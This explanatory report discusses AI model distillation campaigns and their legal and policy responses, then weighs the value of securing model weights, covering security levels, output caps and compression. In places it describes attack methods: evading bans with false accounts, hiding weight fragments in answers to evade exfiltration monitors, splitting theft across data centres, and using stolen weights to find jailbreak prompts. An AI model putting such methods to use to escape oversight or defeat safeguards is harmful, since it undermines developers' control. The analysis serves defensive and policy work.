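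Computer crime law may fit the campaigns better than either contract or trade secret law. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorization. In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), a US appeals court held that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the Act. But the court found that Power Ventures did violate it by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its IP address. A copier who opens new accounts after a ban is doing something very similar. Just Security also considers this law a more direct fit, because the copiers used false credentials, but warns that charges against people in China would be hard to enforce.

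### What the US government has done

Michael Kratsios made his accusation against foreign copiers in NSTM-4, a memorandum on "adversarial distillation" that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued to federal agencies on 23 April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model 'Exploitation' by Chinese Rivals* (2026) describes the memo as the first major American response to the companies' complaints. According to Asia Times, the memo also acknowledges that distilled models do not match the full performance of the originals.

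Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) lists four commitments the administration makes in NSTM-4: to share information about campaigns with American AI companies, help those companies coordinate, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. The memo imposes no penalty. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) argues that the memo needs specific ways to hold copiers accountable and a link to controls on advanced chips.

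Antitrust law also makes coordination harder. Competitors that exchange information risk breaking it, and uncertainty about its limits has restricted what AI companies tell each other about distillation. Just Security argues that courts would probably let companies share narrow kinds of information, such as the signs of a fraudulent account network, but expects cautious company lawyers to be reluctant to approve this. It recommends a joint statement from the antitrust agencies, like their 2014 statement on sharing information about cyber threats.

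A bill in Congress would go further than the memo. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), as introduced on 15 April, defines a "model extraction attack" broadly enough to cover distillation. The definition requires taking a closed American model's capabilities, without authorization, to build or improve another model. It also requires getting around access controls, using false or unauthorized credentials, or breaking terms that forbid training on the model's outputs, so an ordinary breach of contract could meet this second requirement.

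Officials could infer the copier's purpose from signs such as the volume and timing of the queries. They would have 180 days to identify attackers, and would then publish their names. They would also have to consider adding later offenders to the *Entity List*, which names foreign companies that need a license to receive certain American technology. The president could block attackers' property in the United States, but would not have to. Just Security considers this discretion useful because the government could offer to withhold the sanction if a company stopped its attacks. It also hopes the required assessment would show how much each company depends on distillation.

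The bill applies only to foreign companies, but it covers those from any country, because any foreign company that carries out an attack counts as an "entity of concern". A French startup could therefore face sanctions for breaking OpenAI's terms, but an American company could not.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act by 43 votes to none (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the bill would cost $35 million through 2031 (*H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). In October, members of both parties proposed a narrower bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on countering distillation (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

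Penalties have come more slowly. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that a government panel had approved adding the companies to the Entity List, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the government had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation. On 20 November, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on competition with China included a recommendation to "impose costs on illicit extraction".

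Days later, the US government did blacklist Apex, a Singapore unit of Alibaba, but the case was about chips. *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alibaba denies that Apex diverted restricted chips and will contest the listing.

Putting a company on the US Entity List doesn't necessarily stop it from distilling. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025 because of its alleged support for China's military, yet Anthropic accuses it of distilling Claude in the summer of 2026. Restrictions on computing power may do more. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months but expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing power overseas.

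### The position in China and the EU

The Chinese government rejects the accusations, but Chinese law prohibits some of the conduct that American companies complain about. A revised unfair competition law, in force since October 2025, bars businesses from obtaining a competitor's data by fraud or by getting around technical protections. American providers would still have to persuade a Chinese court to apply the law to campaigns against their services, and Anthropic's are not sold in China.

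In 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for the owner of the video app Douyin against a company whose cartoon filter used nearly the same model structure and parameters as Douyin's. The ruling protects weights from copying, but it does not stop a rival from training a different model to draw similar cartoons.

The EU's rule on studying software covers computer programs, and it is unsettled whether a trained model counts as one. EU trade secret rules also generally allow people to study and test publicly available products. But they prohibit acquiring a secret in ways contrary to honest commercial practices, so using false accounts would probably hurt a copier's case in the EU too.

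### Can developers who trained on others' work object?

American AI developers trained their models on other people's books, websites and code, often without permission. When Anthropic complained about distillation in February, Elon Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale", in a remark quoted by Just Security. The charge has some basis, because the judge in Bartz v. Anthropic (2025) ruled that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

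Just Security replies that the two kinds of conduct differ because the distillers used tens of thousands of false accounts to get past restrictions. This distinction is fair when distillation is compared with collecting public web pages, but much less convincing when it is compared with using pirated books. A better reply is that authors can sue American developers in American courts, as they did in Bartz, while Anthropic has little prospect of collecting damages from a company in China. Just Security also argues that the US government has a security interest in the matter regardless of who is right, which may justify government action but doesn't answer the charge of hypocrisy.

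The charge is strongest when a developer claims to own what others learn from its model's answers. Developers defend their own training by arguing that a model can learn from a text without taking the author's protected expression. A distiller can make the same argument, and the answers it trains on probably have no copyright in the first place. Developers could cite Thomson Reuters v. Ross (2025), in which a judge rejected a fair use defense from a company that had trained a competing legal search tool on Thomson Reuters' material, but that material was written by people and protected by copyright.

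A developer avoids this contradiction if it objects only to people using false identities, paying with stolen cards or evading bans. To be consistent, it would also have to respect other people's access restrictions when it collects its own training data.

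## Does guarding the weights still matter if behavior can be copied?

Guarding the weights matters most for models and abilities that outsiders can't query. Someone copying a model learns only from the answers its provider gives out, while someone who steals the weights also gets whatever the provider has filtered or never released. Strong weight security protects much less when the model is public and has nearly equal open rivals.

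### What a thief gets and a copier doesn't

| | Thief of the weights | Copier who trains on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exactness | A perfect copy | A student with its own strengths and mistakes |
| Earliest start | As soon as the developer has trained the model | Usually once the developer sells access |
| Main costs | The break-in, then chips to run the model | The answers, a base model and further training |
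| Skill needed | Enough to run and fine-tune a model | Enough to train a competitive one |
| What the developer can watch | The break-in, if it notices | The queries, but not how people use the finished copy |
| Safeguards | Filters and account checks disappear at once, and retraining can remove refusals | Usually few to begin with |
| Filtered or unreleased abilities | All of them | Mostly missing, though some may develop anyway |

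A thief needs little hardware to run a stolen model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 1 terabyte. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold the model. A government or a well-funded criminal group could get those easily. Serving millions of customers takes far more chips, which is one reason Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, doubts a thief could make money by selling public access. The original developer could run the same model more cheaply.

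A thief who sold access would also risk exposure. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on any service it suspects. This is a defensive use of the hidden key from the theory of black boxes. Theft therefore suits someone who wants to use the model privately, such as for surveillance or weapons research.

The earlier someone steals a model's weights, the more time the theft saves. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and open models catch up in July. Someone who steals the weights in January has the model six months before everyone else can download an equivalent. Stealing them in April saves three months, and stealing them in July saves little time.

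Stolen weights also reveal only part of how to build the next model. According to Banerjee, they show the architecture but few of the training methods. A thief might learn more if the developer had trained the model on internal documents, because the thief could then question it about them. By contrast, a copier who can use a model's answers to train a competitive one already has much of the skill needed to train another.

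But an exact copy is ideal for planning attacks on the original. A thief can use the weights to search for prompts that defeat the model's refusal training, without sending the developer any suspicious queries, and then use those prompts on the live service.

### The case that weight security is overrated

A rival can already buy much of what it wants from a model. Five of the companies that Anthropic accused in September together collected about 190 million exchanges without stealing any weights. A rival that can't get such answers can wait a few months for an open model of similar quality. Banerjee mentions that another country might pay over $100 million for stolen weights, but questions whether the weights would be worth much if open models are only a couple of months behind.

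Security also slows work. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, defends weight security but accepts that a company acting alone would slow its research and products if it raised security dramatically. Giving only a few employees access to the weights makes it harder for others to contribute. Suppose the measures slow research by 10%. The company then loses about 1.2 months of progress a year, or 40% of a three-month lead. If a theft happens once in ten years and sets the company back three months, the measures delay it more than the theft does, by about 12 months over the decade.

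The protection may also fail, because an attacker has many ways in and needs to succeed only once. "Security doomer" is Miles Brundage's half-joking name for people who think companies can't protect AI systems from sophisticated state attackers, or can't do so without slowing research too much.

I find this case persuasive for a model that is already on sale and has close rivals among open models. But it covers only the developer's commercial lead. A theft that gave a hostile group an unfiltered model could do far more harm than three months of lost progress.

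### Copying needs access

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that every distillation attack it had disrupted since February had targeted a generally available model. It said it had seen no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which only selected users can access. This is the best available evidence that copiers target models that are easy to access, and it suggests that the main threat to a restricted model is theft of its weights.

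However, the evidence is weaker than it looks. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5, which Anthropic sells to the public with stricter filters. A copier who questioned Fable 5 was therefore learning from the Mythos weights, except on the subjects the filters block. Restricting access to Mythos 5 mainly protected those subjects. Anthropic also can't count attempts it didn't notice.

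Brundage thinks people overstate what distillation achieves. He points out that DeepSeek's R1 did not match OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks, even if DeepSeek had distilled one of them. But he was writing when GPT-4.5 was new, and open models have improved greatly since then. His more general argument has held up better. He argues that some weights will always be worth protecting, because they were very expensive to train or are used for sensitive work, so someone should develop the means to protect them.

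Banerjee doubts the value of most stolen weights but makes an exception for an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. A lagging country could use it to catch up. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's report on weight security, proposes a national effort to protect American AI systems from the most capable state hackers.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in July 2026 that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it. If that is right, stealing the weights is the faster way to close the remaining gap. Amodei has an obvious interest in the matter, but the measured gaps are mostly consistent with his claim.

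Preventing distillation could make theft of the weights more likely. The blogger's summary of Anthropic's August report lists this as one reason weight security is getting harder. Each new identity check or limit on reasoning traces makes a model's answers harder to get, which makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison. A developer that strengthens its defenses against distillation may therefore need to strengthen its weight security as well.

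### From five security levels to current practice

RAND set out the standard vocabulary in 2024, in *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report identified 38 distinct ways to attack a developer and estimated which attackers could manage each one. It then defined five security levels by whom a system could probably keep out:

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
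| SL2 | Professional hackers who attack opportunistically |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | The most capable state hackers in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The same hackers when the theft is a top priority for them |

At SL5, the defender has to assume that a powerful government will spend heavily on the attack and use methods that aren't publicly known.

Developers started well below that. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart said that some weights were still on researchers' own laptops, though she expected companies to increasingly keep them inside data centers.

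When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted a stricter standard called ASL-3, which has more than 100 security controls. A second employee has to approve access to the weights, and employees' computers run only approved software. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold weights. Its February 2026 risk report also lists hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts and a rule that rejects sensitive operations from unapproved locations, even with valid passwords.

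ASL-3 is meant to stop most criminals, activists and corporate spies. It does not cover state hackers with newly discovered attack methods, or insiders with lasting access to systems that process the weights. According to the blogger's summary, Anthropic added in August that no frontier developer could yet stop such attackers.

A developer's security also depends on its suppliers. Anthropic offers Claude through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights can't be safer than the companies that host them, and that Anthropic had promised to withstand espionage teams at those same companies. This is a fair objection, because limits on Anthropic's staff don't stop an administrator at a cloud company.

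Anthropic's current policy recommends SL4 for the industry, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. It also includes plans to research unusual ways of keeping out the best-resourced attackers. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) turns SL5, RAND's highest security level, into requirements for AI data centers. These recommendations and plans don't show that any developer has reached either level.

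Governments have asked for much less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfer, but doesn't set a security level. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, a policy proposal from June 2026, would count any unauthorized removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident.

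### How long does a terabyte take to leave?

Weights have one advantage over most secrets, which is that they are very large. A spy can photograph a page of design notes, but nobody can photograph a terabyte. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt proposed using this in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. If hardware caps the total data that can leave the servers, an intruder who controls every machine behind the cap still has to wait:

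time to steal the model = size of the model / data allowed out per day

Sending out the weights of a 1-terabyte model takes 10 days at 100 gigabytes (GB) a day, 100 days at 10 GB a day, and nearly three years at 1 GB a day.

But answers to customers leave by the same route, so the cap can't be lower than the amount of text customers receive. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates very roughly that OpenAI sends out about 1 TB of text a day. A cap just high enough for that traffic would let a 1 TB model leave in one day.

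A thief who used the whole cap would cut off every customer, which someone would soon notice. But a working cap needs some spare capacity for busy periods, and a patient thief could use only that. The provider can improve its position by compressing the text before it crosses the boundary and restoring it on the other side. Text generally compresses much better than weights do. Suppose customers receive 1 TB a day and the provider allows 20% extra:

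| | Daily cap | Thief blocks all customers | Thief uses only the spare capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 1.2 TB | 20 hours | 5 days |
| Text compressed to a tenth of its size | 0.12 TB | 8 days | 50 days |

Compressing text to a tenth of its size is realistic. A language model can compress text well because it predicts each next word. The post's compressor, adapted to each subject, reduced chatbot conversations to about 9% of their original size. Having the model shorten its own answers to mathematics and coding questions reduced them to about 3%. In another approach, a small model outside the boundary does most of the work and asks the guarded model ten yes-or-no questions. Sending only the ten answers could make the theft take 250 days, but the method fails on many questions, so it isn't ready for customers.

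The size estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. A commenter on the post suggested 1 to 10 TB of answers per data center per day, and model sizes in the same range. Without compression, the theft could then take from about two hours to ten days. The provider also has to add up the caps at all its sites. If ten data centers each hold a 1 TB model and each allow 100 GB a day, someone who has broken into all of them can take a different tenth from each and have the whole model in a day.

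A cap only delays the thief, so the provider also has to notice the theft and stop it in time. An intruder who controls a server could hide pieces of the weights in the wording of its answers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) proposed checking for this in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* by comparing answers with what a trusted server would have produced. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) conclude in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* that such checks can limit the leak but can't stop it completely, because a server has to send answers to be useful.

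Caps work far better for a model that few people use. The compression post estimates that about 20 AI safety researchers, including their coding agents, received a total of 0.7 GB a day. At that rate, smuggling out a 1 TB model would take almost four years. With 2,000 people using the model at the same rate, it would take two weeks without compression and about five months with it.

### What protection buys for four models

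Anthropic has no plans to release an internal model it calls "Model 2", which appears to be more powerful than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Outsiders can't buy the model's answers, so securing its weights protects nearly everything that makes it valuable. A tight cap on its output is also practical because only employees need that output. The company still has to guard employees' accounts, since someone with a stolen login could query the model the way customers query a released one.

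The stakes are higher if such a model speeds up research. Banerjee imagines one that makes AI research five times faster, so that six months of use would produce as much as two and a half years of ordinary work. Anthropic's models have not reached that speedup. In August the company judged that they were accelerating its progress but had not quite doubled it, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the evidence in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

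For a model with vetted users, such as Mythos, access control matters as much as weight security. In April 2026, contractors at data-labeling companies used a flaw to get an API key that gave them access to Mythos Preview, and the model was exposed for about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors took no weights. Anthropic learned of the gap from an outside tip and closed it within 90 minutes.

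Mowshowitz thinks the contractors probably didn't work on biological weapons, and worries more that someone used the key for distillation. Two weeks could have been long enough, because Anthropic's working definition of a successful distillation attack starts at about 10,000 transcripts, which an automated program could collect at about 700 a day. There is no public evidence that this happened. The episode does show that a careless supplier can leak access to a model even if nobody steals its weights.

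Fable 5 is a public model with strong safeguards. Copiers can buy examples of its general coding and reasoning, so weight security can't keep those skills from them. It does protect the skills that the filters block. Zhipu gave up trying to distill Fable's cyber skills, but someone who stole the weights would have had them immediately, because the filters are separate from the weights. Fable 5 also shares its weights with Mythos 5, the restricted model, so Mythos 5 is only as safe as the servers that run Fable 5 for the public. Those servers need a high cap, so Anthropic can't give Mythos 5 the low cap that would suit its small group of users.

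The filters protect less if a copy can develop dangerous abilities from harmless answers, as Anthropic's research suggests. In one case, Kaunismaa and colleagues used harmless answers to close about 40% of the gap in dangerous ability between an open model and a stronger closed one. If that result holds more widely, weight security would still protect the remaining 60% for as long as open models lacked that ability.

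Heavy protection is hardest to justify for a public model when open models are nearly as good. Kimi K3.1 Pro has beaten Claude Fable 5.1 on at least one general index, so someone who wants that level of general ability can download it legally. A thief might still want Fable's weights to get better cyber skills, since open models are further behind there, or to have an exact copy to practice attacks on. For a model without those skills, ordinary commercial security is probably enough. Anthropic already makes this distinction. In February it did not require ASL-3 protection for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of its main models.

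### Safety plans that depend on a lead

Some plans for handling dangerous AI assume that careful developers will stay ahead. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander writes that closed models have stayed about six months ahead of open ones. He reasons that if the closed models are safe and the open ones aren't, the closed ones would have six months to warn people and prepare.

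A plan like this should not assume a fixed six-month lead. In early December, the best open model was only about three months behind on the index Raschka used, and distillation could shorten the lead further. If hackers stole a model on the day its developer finished training it, there would be no time to prepare for it.

A single theft removes the developer's lead only until its next model is ready. Lasting access to the developer's systems is much worse, because it can give the intruder every new model. Finding and removing intruders may therefore matter as much to keeping the lead as preventing the first break-in.

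A developer can keep copiers further behind by delaying its releases. Delay makes security more important, because the unreleased model becomes the most valuable thing to steal. The protection has to be in place before training finishes. It also has to cover training know-how, which can leak through conversation, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns, and limits on outgoing data won't stop that. Better security could encourage a race, since a lead is worth more when rivals can't steal it.

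Plans to contain dangerous abilities have a similar time limit. Filters and weight security can keep one model's abilities from spreading, but they can't stop another developer from independently building a model with the same abilities and publishing its weights. Amodei points out that nobody can withdraw released weights, and that monitoring how people use them is very hard.

The value of such a delay depends on what defenders can do with it. Anthropic held Mythos 5 back from general release and set up Project Glasswing to help secure critical software. Six months is long enough to fix many software flaws, but far too short to prepare for engineered viruses, which Amodei expects would take years to defend against even in the best case. Weight security can give defenders useful time against cyberattacks, but a plan for biological weapons also needs some way to deal with open models that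 reach the same abilities.
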